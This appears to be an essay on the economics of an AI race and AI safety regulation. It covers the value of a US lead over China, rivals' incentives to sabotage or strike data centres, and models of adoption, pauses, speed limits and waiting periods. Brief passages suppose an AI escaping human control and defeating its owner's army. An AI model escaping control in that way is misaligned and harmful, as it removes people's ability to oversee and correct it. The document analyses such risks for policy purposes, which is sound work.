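Even people who would accept a large risk from AI may sacrifice a lot to reduce it if they can. With logarithmic utility, 30 percent growth and a 3 percent discount rate, Growiec and Prettner's planner would accept a 45 percent risk if the only alternative were no AI. The same planner would give up 87.5 percent of consumption every year to remove a 10 percent risk. Because the economy grows so fast, that sacrifice would delay reaching any given standard of living by only about seven years.

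## Valuing a lead over a rival

The calculations so far treat humanity as a single decision-maker. A government that found waiting worthwhile by those calculations might still refuse to wait, because a rival could keep developing AI. Its choice then depends partly on how much a lead is worth. A lead here is the number of months by which one developer or country is ahead of the next. Its value, like the loss from delay, changes with the growth rate.

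### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for racing in "Situational Awareness", a 2024 essay series. In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, he argues that once AI can do the work of AI researchers, hundreds of millions of copies could make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less. He applies this argument to the rivalry between the United States and China in *The Free World Must Prevail*.

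Aschenbrenner's main example of a decisive technological lead is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, and the American-led coalition barely matched it in troops and tanks. But the coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead, and it won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, because AI could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. The leader might even be able to find and destroy a rival's submarines and missile launchers before the rival could use them. If AI improved fast enough, he adds, a lead of a few months might suffice.

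He also argues that growth could reach tens of percent a year, and that within a decade at most the leader's economy would be far larger than those of the countries behind it. Robot factories would then produce millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones.

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson, who wrote the Open Philanthropy report on explosive growth, asks the narrower question of whether a country could dominate the world purely by growing, without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm. He calls the essay speculative and his conclusions lightly held. He starts from the premise that growth may keep accelerating once AI can do both mental and physical work. Larger economies would then grow faster than smaller ones, and the leader could end up producing more than 99 percent of the world's output.

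### What a lead is worth at a steady growth rate

Suppose one country's growth rises from 2 percent to a faster rate, and its rival's growth rises to the same rate d years later. The leader's output relative to the rival's goes up by

((1 + g1) / (1 + g0))^d − 1

where g0 is 2 percent and g1 is the faster rate. A one-year lead at 30 percent growth gives 1.30/1.02 − 1, or about 27 percent. From then on both countries grow at 30 percent, so the gap stays at 27 percent.

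Dominance requires much more. A country with a quarter of world output, roughly the American share, produces a third as much as the rest of the world combined. To reach nine tenths of world output, it must produce nine times as much as the rest, a 27-fold rise in that ratio. If it grows at 30 percent a year while everyone else stays at 2 percent, this takes ln 27 / ln(1.30/1.02), or about 14 years.

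| Yearly growth with AI | Gain in relative output from a one-year lead | World share after a one-year lead, starting from 25 percent | Years of growing alone to reach half of world output | Years of growing alone to reach nine tenths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 percent | 1.5 percent | 25.3 percent | 75 | 226 |
| 10 percent | 8 percent | 26.4 percent | 15 | 44 |
| 30 percent | 27 percent | 29.8 percent | 4.5 | 14 |

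So even at 30 percent growth, a country that reaches that rate a year before everyone else raises its share of world output from 25 to 30 percent. That is a large shift by historical standards, but it is not domination. The last two columns also assume that the rest of the world gets nothing from AI for years. If other countries grew at 10 percent using bought or copied AI, the 14 years would become 20.

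Aschenbrenner's claim about a decade needs the same assumption. Ten years of growth at 30 percent a year for the leader and 2 percent for the rival would multiply the leader's relative output by 11. But the rival's growth would have to stay at 2 percent for the whole decade, and his essay gives reasons to doubt that it would. He thinks China could build enough chips and power stations to compete, and that poor security at American laboratories would let it steal the algorithms.

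For the United States and China, the size of their economies matters as well as timing. China's GDP is about 65 percent of America's. An American lead of one year at 30 percent growth would reduce that share to 51 percent, and a Chinese lead of one year would raise it to 83 percent. To match America's GDP, China would need a lead of 1.8 years at 30 percent growth, nearly 6 years at 10 percent, or about 30 years at 3.5 percent.

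### What could turn a lead into dominance

The steady rates in the table leave out Davidson's main point, which is that growth may accelerate. In his simplest version, each country's output follows

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − k × Y0 × t)

where Y0 is its output at the start, t is the number of years and k sets the speed. The growth rate at any moment is k times output, so whoever is bigger grows faster. Suppose the leader starts with an output of 110 and its rival with 100, and they begin by growing at about 11 and 10 percent a year. The leader's advantage rises from 10 percent to 22 percent after five years and 83 percent after eight. After nine years the leader is 11 times as large.

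By that point its economy is doubling about every three weeks, so the result depends heavily on the fastest growth that is physically possible. In this example the leader reaches any given size about 11 months before the rival. If growth stops accelerating once economies double every two years, the leader ends up 37 percent ahead. If they can double every year, it ends up 88 percent ahead, and if they can double every month, it ends up about 1,900 times as large. Davidson estimates that physical capital would take about a year to double soon after AI matched human abilities, and he thinks doubling within weeks is plausible at the limits of technology. A short lead therefore leads to dominance only if growth far exceeds the 30 percent a year that people usually call explosive.

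Trade makes it still harder for one country to pull away, because countries that trade with each other grow as a bloc. America, with 25 percent of world output, would fall behind the rest of the world if the other countries traded among themselves. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output before it can pull away. America and its allies already have that much. As a precedent for America getting there alone, he cites the industrial revolution, when Britain's share of world output rose eightfold. If America's output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, its share would go from a quarter to a little over 70 percent. That would take between eight and nine years if America grew 30 percent a year and everyone else grew 2 percent.

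Another objection is that no country makes everything it needs. The United States, for example, would have to rediscover much of what the Dutch company ASML knows before it could make advanced chips alone. Davidson doesn't find this convincing, because if a sudden break in trade temporarily cut everyone's output to a third, a country with more than half of the total would still have more than half. That country could also threaten such a break to get better terms, or withdraw from trade gradually. If its economy doubled every year, it would soon make up the loss.

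He takes copying much more seriously. Countries behind the frontier can imitate discoveries that the leading country had to make, which is how Japan and China grew so quickly in the twentieth century. OpenAI's announcement of its reasoning model o1 was enough to make similar systems much easier to build. Customers abroad can train their own models on the answers they buy, and anyone who buys a robot can take it apart. American companies would also want to sell their AI abroad, because most of the world's factories and workers are there. An American AI might tell workers in a German factory how to build better robots, which would then be in Germany.

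A government could stop this only by blocking sales that make its own country richer. Davidson thinks a lone democracy is unlikely to do that. He finds it more plausible for an American-led alliance that wants to outgrow authoritarian countries, or for a small group that has seized power in a coup. He is unsure whether copying would prevent one country or bloc from taking more than 90 percent of world output.

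One reader answered him in the LessWrong forum discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*. The reader argues that once AI systems do all the research, no human knows the secrets, no human spy can join the team, and AI systems are easier to stop from leaking than a whole industry of people. Even a small nation with a head start of years, or possibly months, could then outgrow everyone else, as long as nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong embargo. The claim about leaks looks optimistic after the Hugging Face incident.

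A leader could also try to make a temporary advantage permanent. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, and a country that claimed most of the rest while ahead would keep that share after its rivals caught up technically. Davidson expects that without such a claim, the leader would eventually reach the limits of technology and the others would catch up.

He even considers whether a single company could do it. A company that started with $1 trillion worth of machines and doubled them every month would have $512 trillion worth after nine months, more than the $400 trillion of productive capital in the rest of the world. He thinks this is unlikely because it would require a monopoly on the best AI, extraordinarily fast machines and a government that does not step in.

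Military use is the most direct way to turn a lead into dominance, and it hardly depends on GDP. A country that could disable its rival's power grid and missile launchers would not need a larger economy. The military advantage from a lead depends on how fast military technology advances. If AI fits a century of progress into a decade, each year of lead is worth ten years of ordinary progress. A lead of two to three years, which is within Aschenbrenner's range, would then produce a gap like the one in the Gulf War, while a lead of six months would amount to five years of ordinary progress. With faster progress, a proportionally shorter lead would produce the same gap.

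However, an army with better weapon designs still has to test, build and deploy the weapons. Nuclear deterrence is also harder to overcome than the Iraqi army was. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence. It also cites *Against racing to AGI* (2025), an earlier paper by two of the three, for the view that espionage could make any advantage short-lived. A cyberattack needs no factories, so it is the most plausible way for a lead of months to matter.

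### If AI spreads slowly

At 3.5 percent growth, a year's lead is worth 1.5 percent of relative output, less than most countries gain or lose in an ordinary business cycle. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, gives a historical reason to expect the advantage to be small. In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding*, he explains that technologies have a large effect only when they spread to the people who could use them. For a general-purpose technology such as electricity, those people work in nearly every part of the economy. The country that spreads the technology most widely is the one that rises, even if another country invented it.

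Ding's 2024 book, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, tests this on three industrial revolutions. Germany had the leading chemists of the late nineteenth century, but the United States overtook Britain by using machine tools and basic chemical processes across many industries. Japan dominated consumer electronics in the 1980s, but computers spread more widely through the American economy and led to the productivity boom of the 1990s. Ding attributes the difference mainly to education and training that gave many ordinary engineers the skills to apply the new technology. By that standard, he considers the United States better placed than China to benefit from AI.

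Several scholars question Ding's theory in the roundtable *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025). Daniel Drezner says it is hard to tell in advance which technologies will be general-purpose. He adds that if Ding is right, changes in power begin decades before anyone sees them, which is too long a horizon for most politicians. David Kang doubts the comparison with Japan, because China has four times America's population and could match its economy with a quarter of America's income per person. Ding replies that power depends on efficiency as well as size, and that Japan came closer to matching America's economy than China has so far, with a GDP that peaked at 71 percent of America's.

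Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen ask whether AI might differ from earlier technologies because it replaces workers and could drive its own spread. In Ding's cases, the shortage was of engineers who knew how to use the new machines. AI that could do their work would remove the shortage, and a head start would matter more. Ding's theory therefore fits the low-growth picture well, but it can't be used to show that this picture is correct.

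How well a country adopts AI can matter more than whether it leads at the frontier. Suppose two countries use AI, but one adopts it better and grows at 3.5 percent a year while the other grows at 3 percent. After three years, the better adopter has gained 1.5 percent on the other, as much as it would from a one-year lead at the frontier. After 20 years, it has gained 10 percent. Training engineers, helping small firms and fixing slow public offices could then do more for national power than reaching the next model first. Ding thinks American policymakers are too fixated on keeping inventions from leaking to China. He considers it self-destructive to turn away Chinese students, who add to America's supply of AI engineers.

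Adoption still matters when growth is explosive. A country that grew at 25 percent a year while its rival grew at 30 percent would fall as far behind in about six years as if it had started a year late. At these rates a lead and good adoption are both valuable, whereas at 3.5 percent growth a lead is worth very little.

The Harvard economist Jason Furman reaches a similar view without relying on history. In an interview with Sweet (2026), *Who'll win AI race?*, he says the race has no finish line. He compares AI models to cars that keep getting faster, where the difference between 100 and 500 miles an hour matters to racing drivers but not to people driving to work. He also doubts that AI companies will dominate their markets as Google and Facebook did. People joined Facebook because their friends were on it, but someone can use Claude while their friends use ChatGPT, and switching is fairly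 easy. He expects America and China to keep copying each other's discoveries.

Furman makes exceptions for some advanced research and for cybersecurity and military espionage, where the second-best model may not be good enough. A low growth forecast therefore removes most of the economic reason for racing but leaves the military one. Anyone who relies on the military reason should say which abilities matter and how a lead of months would produce them. Their answer might justify a specialised defence programme, but would not obviously justify speeding up the whole industry.

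There is not yet much evidence about which country is gaining more from AI. US productivity growth is healthy but ordinary, and most executives surveyed in early 2026 had seen no effect from AI at their firms. China's strengths may lie outside the best models. Zhou (2026), in *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms*, reports that the survey found China strong in AI for the physical world, such as robotics and manufacturing. This fits poorly with Ding's forecast, which gives more weight to software skills and ordinary businesses' use of computing. But a survey of firms doesn't measure national output, and the survey and the forecast could both be right about different industries.

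### How far ahead the United States is

Most recent estimates put the best American models six to nine months ahead of the best Chinese ones.

| Source | Date | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| *South China Morning Post* | July 2026 | Gap narrowing |
| *New York Times* | September 2026 | Around six months |
| *China Daily* | October 2026 | Around 3 percent in performance |
| Hoover Institution | November 2026 | Six to nine months |
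| *Tom's Hardware* | November 2026 | May grow to as much as nine months |

The figure of around six months comes from Western experts whose views Volz and Metz (2026) summarise in *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge*. They warn that it oversimplifies the relationship, because China is behind in some areas and ahead in others. Dan Wang gives the range of six to nine months in *America and China*, published in the Hoover Institution's Freedom Frequency.

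The estimates differ on whether the gap between American and Chinese AI models is narrowing or widening. In July, Chow described Chinese advances that had put American companies and policymakers under pressure (*As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, 2026). By late November, Ahmed expected the gap to widen because of American export controls, the immaturity of Chinese chips and a crackdown on distillation (training one model on another's answers) (*Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, 2026).

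China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reports a performance gap of around 3 percent, the smallest on record. China Daily is a state newspaper with a reason to prefer a small number, but a gap of that size could still mean a US lead of six months. If the best scores on a test rise by half a point a month, a model that is three points behind is six months behind. Tests also become less informative as models approach full marks, and comparisons of public models miss those that companies keep for their own use. The lead is probably real and probably shorter than a year, but nobody can measure it to the month.

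The growth rate matters more to the economic argument than this uncertainty does. A lead of six to nine months raises relative output by about 1 percent at 3.5 percent growth, 4 to 6 percent at 10 percent growth and 13 to 20 percent at 30 percent growth. These figures assume that a lead in models becomes an equal lead in the economy, which may not happen. A Chinese factory owner using a six-month-old model could easily be ahead of an American one who hasn't started using AI.

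Computing power could matter more than a lead of some months. Wang estimates that the United States has about seven times as much of it as China. In the explosive-growth models, AI systems do the work of workers, and the number of chips limits how many a country can run. If the leader's economy grew 30 percent a year and its rival's grew 2 percent, the lead would have to last eight years to produce a sevenfold difference in output. The American advantage in computing power may not last either. Data centres need a great deal of electricity, and Aschenbrenner noted in 2024 that China had added about as much generating capacity in a decade as the United States had altogether.

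A lead is also harder to keep over dozens of rival companies than over one, since any of them could have the next good idea. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three leading American companies against dozens of capable Chinese ones.

### Why a valuable lead invites attack

A rival that expects a lead in AI to bring dominance also has a reason to use force to prevent that lead. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that no great power would do nothing while another built an AI that could give it control of the world. The rival would feel threatened whether the project succeeded or its makers lost control of the AI. It could begin by spying and then secretly corrupt the model's training, much as the Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iran's nuclear programme. If that failed, it could openly attack the data centres'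 cooling or power supply and, as a last resort, fire missiles at the data centres.

Hendrycks and colleagues think such attacks would be hard to stop. A buried data centre could take three to five times as long to build and cost several hundred billion dollars in total, and spies and hackers could still reach it. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and believe it could be stable if each side understood it. They still want countries to compete by adopting AI and making their own chips, but to give up any attempt at a monopoly on superintelligence.

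Faster growth could make attacking the leader more tempting for a rival. Imagine a rival that cares only about the size of its economy relative to the leader's. A one-year lead would reduce that relative size by 1.4 percent at 3.5 percent growth, 7 percent at 10 percent and 22 percent at 30 percent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a strike would cancel the lead but carry a one-in-ten chance of a war that halved the rival's economy. The expected loss from striking is 5 percent, so a strike makes sense at 10 or 30 percent growth but not at 3.5 percent. If the rival expected to lose its independence, it might accept a much greater risk of war.

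In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Katzke and Futerman turn this into an objection to the case for racing. That case assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and know it. But a rational government that knew it would treat a rival's project as a threat to its survival. Racing would then be safe only in one of three situations:

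- The rival does not understand what is at stake, which contradicts the assumption.
- The project stays secret, which is very hard for something that needs so many chips and so much power.
- The rival thinks it can win, in which case the race is close and victory uncertain.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that governments that accept these assumptions should instead agree not to build superintelligence, and verify that each side complies. They also note that AI may spread gradually, as earlier industrial technologies did. Other countries could then probably keep up, and there would be no decisive advantage to give any country a reason to attack or race. The general technological competition that most American politicians favour does not require a race to superintelligence.

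The same assumptions imply two other dangers. An AI strong enough to defeat a great power's army could also defeat its owner's army if it escaped control. Even if it didn't, the few people who commanded it would have more power at home than any democracy could safely allow.

Rendall and colleagues are less certain that anyone would attack. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it exists, and cyberattacks might not stop a project. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either risking nuclear war over what looks like a harmless computing project. But the United States did risk nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and a government might do so again if it could see that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself. Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, is already a likely place for a war to start.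 Aschenbrenner expects a strong temptation to strike first, so he and his critics mostly agree on this point.

Rivalry also raises the risk of catastrophe that officials might accept. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. They fear that in an AI race officials would accept a double-digit chance of losing control if the alternative was falling behind. In the earlier worked example, the cutoff risk at curvature 2 was 2, 5 or 6 percent, depending on the growth rate. If officials believe that holding back would let the rival dominate them, and that life would then be worth a fifth less than life without AI, the cutoffs rise to 22, 24 and 25 percent. If two countries each independently took a 24 percent risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 42 percent.

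Fear of domination raises the cutoff far more than growth does. But that fear has to rest on the same assumptions about AI as the rest of the argument. Someone who expects 3.5 percent growth has no economic reason to think that a rival with a short lead would dominate, and would need a specific military reason.

Aschenbrenner also values a lead as protection against catastrophe. A country two years ahead could stop for six months at a dangerous moment to work on safety and still be in front, while a country two months ahead could not. Once the leading country was certain to win, it could offer its rivals a share of the benefits in return for accepting safety rules. This is a serious argument for having a lead, but the present lead of six to nine months is too short to provide this protection. A six-month stop would use up between two thirds and all of it, and the extra year or two that Amodei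 wants for safety research would exceed it.

The plan also assumes that the leading country would choose to use its lead to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the Trump administration would, since it has announced that it wants global dominance in AI but has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what people intend. A government that believed every month mattered for dominance would find it hard to give up six months unless its rival stopped too.

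China may not be racing to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and Chinese officials do not talk publicly as if they were trying to get there first. The United States has also behaved inconsistently, allowing Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Volz and Metz, by contrast, describe a race that both governments consider decisive. If Rendall and colleagues are right, an American sprint could persuade China to start its own.

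## Working out what safety rules buy and what they cost

A government that decides against racing at full speed still has to choose how quickly to let AI improve and spread. Rules that slow AI down reduce its benefits and, if they work, its danger. The growth rate affects both, sometimes in an unexpected direction.

### Adopting AI while learning about its dangers

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) shows that faster growth from a new technology can be a reason to adopt it more slowly. In the paper's model, every industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may at some point cause a disaster, after which only some industries can switch back. Nobody knows whether a disaster will ever come, but people grow more confident that it won't with each year that passes without one. In the main example, the probability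 of a disaster starts at 20 percent, and a disaster that is going to happen takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without a disaster, the probability falls to about 8 percent, and after 40 years to about 3 percent.

An industry should switch once

gain in output this year > chance of disaster this year × chance of being stuck × total loss from being stuck

The growth rate matters most in the last term. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a more capable system does more harm when someone misuses it, so an industry that is stuck suffers a loss that grows every year. Economists value a permanently growing loss by dividing this year's loss by the discount rate minus the growth rate. At a discount rate of 4 percent, a net loss that starts at $1 a year adds up to $71 if the technology improves by 2.6 percent a year, $200 at 3.5 percent and $500 at 3.8 percent. Faster growth also puts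 more of the technology's benefits in the distant future, so a delay of a few years gives up a smaller share of them.

Faster improvement also has an opposing effect, because a technology that improves quickly becomes worth using sooner. Reworking the example shows that industries should start switching after about 9 years if the technology improves by 3.8 percent a year, and after about 18 years if it improves by 2.6 percent. But the slower-improving technology should reach every industry first, after about 40 years compared with almost 60 for the faster one. At 3.5 percent, the low-growth test rate, reaching every industry should take about 46 years.

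The result reverses if the damage is smaller than what the industry produces. An industry stuck with the technology then still produces a net gain, which grows over time. If damage cancels half of each dollar of output, the other half is worth $36 in total at 2.6 percent growth and $250 at 3.8 percent, so faster growth favours faster adoption. A tool that makes a few damaging mistakes fits this case, while one that could help somebody build a weapon fits the original case. Regulators who are unsure which case they face should lean towards caution, because any chance of large damage lengthens the best delay even when the average damage is small.

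These timescales depend heavily on how fast people learn. With 3.5 percent growth, full adoption would be best after about 12 years instead of 46 if a disaster took 2 years on average to arrive instead of 20. The model also requires growth to stay below the discount rate forever, since otherwise the future would have infinite value. At a 4 percent discount rate, it cannot handle growth of 10 or 30 percent. It is best read as an argument that caution can make sense even when growth is low.

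Companies left to themselves adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. Industries may also adopt it in the wrong order. For example, disinformation could be profitable for a social media platform but disastrous for democracy. A tax equal to the expected damage to others would correct this. If a disaster would harm outsiders by an amount equal to the industry's whole output, the right tax at the start of the example is 36 percent of output if the technology improves by 2.6 percent a year, and 100 percent if it improves by 3.5 percent. A single tax rate for every industry cannot fix the order of adoption, so Acemoglu and Lensman also suggest keeping the technology out of the most dangerous industries until the risk has fallen.

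### Learning by use and learning by waiting

In that model, people learn about the danger just by letting time pass, which the economist Joshua Gans calls "lab learning." He points out that many harms appear only when people use a technology. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans 2024) shows that adopting AI quickly can then be the better way to learn about them.

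Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods but may also do damage of 4 each time. If people learn nothing from the first period, adoption is worthwhile only when the probability of damage is below 25 percent. If full adoption in the first period reveals whether AI does damage, and people can easily stop, the cutoff rises to 40 percent. At a probability of 30 percent, the first period has an expected loss of 0.2, but there is a 70 percent chance that AI proves harmless and brings a benefit of 1 in the second.

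At a 20 percent probability of damage, the best plan in this example is full adoption if people can reverse it, but only two-thirds adoption if they cannot. The growth rate has no separate effect here. If faster growth raised benefits and damage by the same proportion, the cutoffs would stay the same.

Gans considers harms such as job losses, misinformation and weaker cybersecurity, which people can notice and respond to. Trial and error is a poor way to find out whether a system will permanently escape human control, because if it did, people could not apply what they had learned. Testing in a controlled setting is a compromise. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose that a regulator decide whether a system can go straight to the public or must go through a trial, and then release or withdraw it based on the results. They find that taxes alone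 do worse, because regulators cannot observe how dangerous developers expect their own systems to be.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for both kinds of learning and ask what a regulator should do without knowing how a company learns or exactly what it wants. They assume that the company knows at least as much as the regulator, gains more than society if the technology succeeds and loses less if it fails. Under these assumptions, the best protection against the worst case is an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far a company may scale up its technology in each period. The regulator revises the cap as evidence arrives. For example, it could limit how much computing power a company may add each quarter.

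The adaptive limit works because scaling up is irreversible in the model. It stops companies from scaling too fast. A company that scales more slowly than the limit allows probably has bad news or expects some, and Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that its restraint never leaves society worse off. An adaptive limit is also the only such policy the regulator would have no reason to abandon later. They show that it remains best when slowing down also gives people time to develop safeguards. The proof supports this type of rule at any growth rate, but a regulator still has to decide how high to set the limit.

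### When slowing down only lengthens the danger

Speed limits can backfire if much of the danger is state hazard rather than step hazard, because slower progress means more time at each risky level:

total hazard = sum over all levels of (state hazard × time spent there) + sum of the step hazards

Suppose technology must double before the world becomes safe, and that each year until then carries a 1 percent chance of catastrophe. Suppose also that the advances themselves carry a 10 percent risk in total, however quickly they happen.

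| Yearly growth of technology | Time in the dangerous period | Risk from state hazard alone | Risk including step hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 35 years | 30 percent | 37 percent |
| 3.5 percent | 20 years | 18 percent | 26 percent |
| 10 percent | 7.3 years | 7 percent | 16 percent |
| 30 percent | 2.6 years | 2.6 percent | 12 percent |

Faster growth makes the world safer in this example, though it cannot bring the total risk below the 10 percent step hazard. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) make the general argument in *Existential Risk and Growth*. If the danger never falls towards zero, catastrophe is eventually certain at any speed. If it does eventually fall, faster progress brings the safe period closer. Stopping progress forever at a level that is already risky is the worst choice.

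They also give a reason to expect the danger to fall. As people become richer, they value another dollar of consumption less and their lives more, so they spend more on safety. In the simulation, technology grows by 2 percent a year and the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe is 0.1 percent today. That risk peaks in about 25 years and then declines, and humanity has a 65 percent chance of surviving indefinitely. This result requires the curvature of utility to be above 1. Under logarithmic utility, safety spending does not rise fast enough and catastrophe is eventually certain.

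Speed contributes little to safety in this simulation. Jumping ten years ahead raises the chance of long-run survival by only about 0.7 percentage points. A safety measure that lowered the danger by 3 percent in every future year would raise that chance by slightly more.

The argument also assumes that all technology speeds up together, including vaccines, security and other protections. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which the danger depends on both technology and safeguards that improve at their own pace. Speeding up only the technology can then turn a survivable future into certain catastrophe. Racing to build AI is closer to this counterexample, since it speeds up AI's capabilities without necessarily speeding up the laws and institutions that must control them. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025), a later version of the paper, concludes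 that the growth rate with the lowest risk is usually positive and may well be high. This is a strong objection to halting technology permanently, but a weak one to pausing for a year or two.

Gan gives a simple test for a short pause. Adding up the monthly chances of catastrophe gives a cumulative hazard H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). A 75 percent risk corresponds to H = 1.39. If development afterwards continues exactly as it would have done, a pause lowers the risk when

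share of later danger that a month's research removes × cumulative hazard still ahead > hazard of waiting for a month

At the start of the 18-month period in Gan's main scenario, the cumulative hazard ahead is 1.39. Research removes about 8.3 percent of that a month, or 0.12, while the system in use is fairly safe and adds only 0.002 a month, so a pause is clearly worthwhile. Near the end, the system in use is very dangerous and little danger remains ahead for research to reduce, so a pause that starts after month 15.9 makes catastrophe more likely.

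Slowing down can also do harm if safety research achieves nothing. One rule in the scenario limits capabilities research to 7.7 percent of a company's computing power, which extends the 18 months to 30. If safety research is useless, the rule raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because people are exposed to each dangerous system for longer.

### Promising both safety and speed

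Much therefore depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. Gan asks what a regulator can promise without that measurement. The AI company in the scenario starts by using 45 percent of its computing power to serve customers, 50 percent to make its models more capable and 5 percent for safety research. Moving everything to safety would multiply safety's share by 20, but because of diminishing returns, the research would go only 2.7 times as fast.

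The regulator wants to keep two promises. The monthly chance of catastrophe must stay below a ceiling of about 1.6 percent for each of three companies, and no stage of development may arrive more than 12 months late, so that a rival cannot overtake. Four steps show when this is impossible:

1. Without safety research, the final model would be 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows. Researchers must therefore halve the danger nearly six times.
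2. With all computing power on safety, and research as productive as the scenario's central estimate, this takes 17.2 months.
3. Development takes 18 months at full speed, and the deadline allows 12 more, which makes 30.
4. If research is less than 17.2/30, or 57 percent, as productive as the central estimate, no rule can keep both promises.

The plan that lowers the risk to 8 percent begins with a year in which all computing power goes to safety research. Computing power doubles every six months, so the company ends the year with four times as much. It can then follow its original development path using an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and keep the rest on safety. Customers get nothing until month 30, so they lose 13 percent of the value of five years' services.

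Both promises hold under this plan if safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as the central estimate. The risk is 8 percent at that threshold and 2 percent at the central estimate. The 75 percent risk at full speed also assumes the central estimate, so comparing it with 8 percent slightly understates the plan's benefit. Between 57 and 69 percent, Gan does not know whether any rule would work.

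The main inputs are judgments by the AI Futures Project, not measurements. They include the 18 months of development, the 75 percent risk, the year a rival would need to catch up, and a guess that strict safety rules could cut the risk to about 40 percent. Gan derives the productivity of research from that guess. Other forecasts of the danger are much lower, and surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10 percent. If full speed carried a 10 percent risk and research were equally productive, the same plan would lower the risk to about 0.6 percent while giving up the same 13 percent of services. The risk would fall by 9 points instead of 67, which is still a large reduction for the services given up.

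The cost depends on how important AI is to the economy. In the Anthropic Institute's three scenarios for 2030, AI raises GDP by 1.6, 8.3 or 32 percent. As a rough guide, losing 13 percent of those gains would cost about 0.2, 1 or 4 percent of GDP. Slower AI progress has a mixed effect on the plan. If full-speed development took 36 months, safety research would need to be only 59 percent as productive as the new central estimate, but customers would wait until month 48 and lose 43 percent of five years' services.

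The best time to pause also depends on how safety research works. If knowledge from early models fully protects later ones, a 12-month pause does the most good at the start. If half of that knowledge is lost along the way and research becomes three times as productive by the end, the best starting date moves to month 9.2. Waiting until then lowers the risk by 48 points instead of 45. This gives some support to Bostrom's advice to pause late, but the gain is small and disappears if old lessons remain useful.

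A regulator who does not know how productive safety research is must also decide whether to limit the risk or set the length of the delay. If the rule limits risk, the 
length of the delay depends on how productive the research turns out to be. In Gan's scenario, a limit that causes a 12-month delay at the central estimate causes a 25-month delay if research is half as productive and a 52-month delay if it is a quarter as productive. A rival a year behind would overtake during either of the longer delays. Rules that set how a company divides its computing power make the dates certain but leave the remaining danger unknown.

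### Catching up after a pause

In Gan's scenario, a 12-month pause at the start delays the end of the period by only 5.2 months, because the supply of chips keeps growing while work on capabilities is stopped. A company that resumes after a year has four times the computing power it had before, so it moves through the remaining stages faster than it would have without the pause.

This makes a pause much cheaper. If growth rises 5.2 months late instead of 12, the share of later income lost falls by more than half.

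| Yearly growth with AI | Later income lost to a 12-month delay | To a 5.2-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 percent | 1.4 percent | 0.6 percent |
| 10 percent | 7 percent | 3 percent |
| 30 percent | 22 percent | 10 percent |

Catching up can make a pause safer even if safety research achieves nothing. The company waits at a stage where its systems are not yet very dangerous, then spends less time at the dangerous stages as it catches up. In the scenario, an early 12-month pause lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points for this reason alone. A pause that begins after month 12.8 raises the probability.

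That result assumes that an advance carries the same risk however fast it happens. If developers who rush make more mistakes, the burst of progress after a pause could be the most dangerous part. The AI Futures Project also worries that unused computing power could produce a very fast takeoff when a slowdown agreement ends. Catch-up also depends on investors buying chips throughout the pause, and a company that could not use them to build better models might order fewer. A rival could still overtake the company before it catches up, because its next advance comes 12 months late, even though the last one comes only 5.2 months late.

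### Waiting periods

Amodei proposed a milder rule, a waiting period, in November 2026. A company that builds a significantly more capable model would have to wait, initially for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to help develop its successors. The aim is to stop AI systems from building their own replacements too fast for people to keep track.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports an AI Futures Project estimate that a period of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about 2 months, and AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. These figures are very uncertain. They assume that the rule begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which Lifland calls generous. Anthropic has committed to trying a 14-day period. If it kept that up throughout the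 takeoff, the two delays would be about 2 and 4 weeks.

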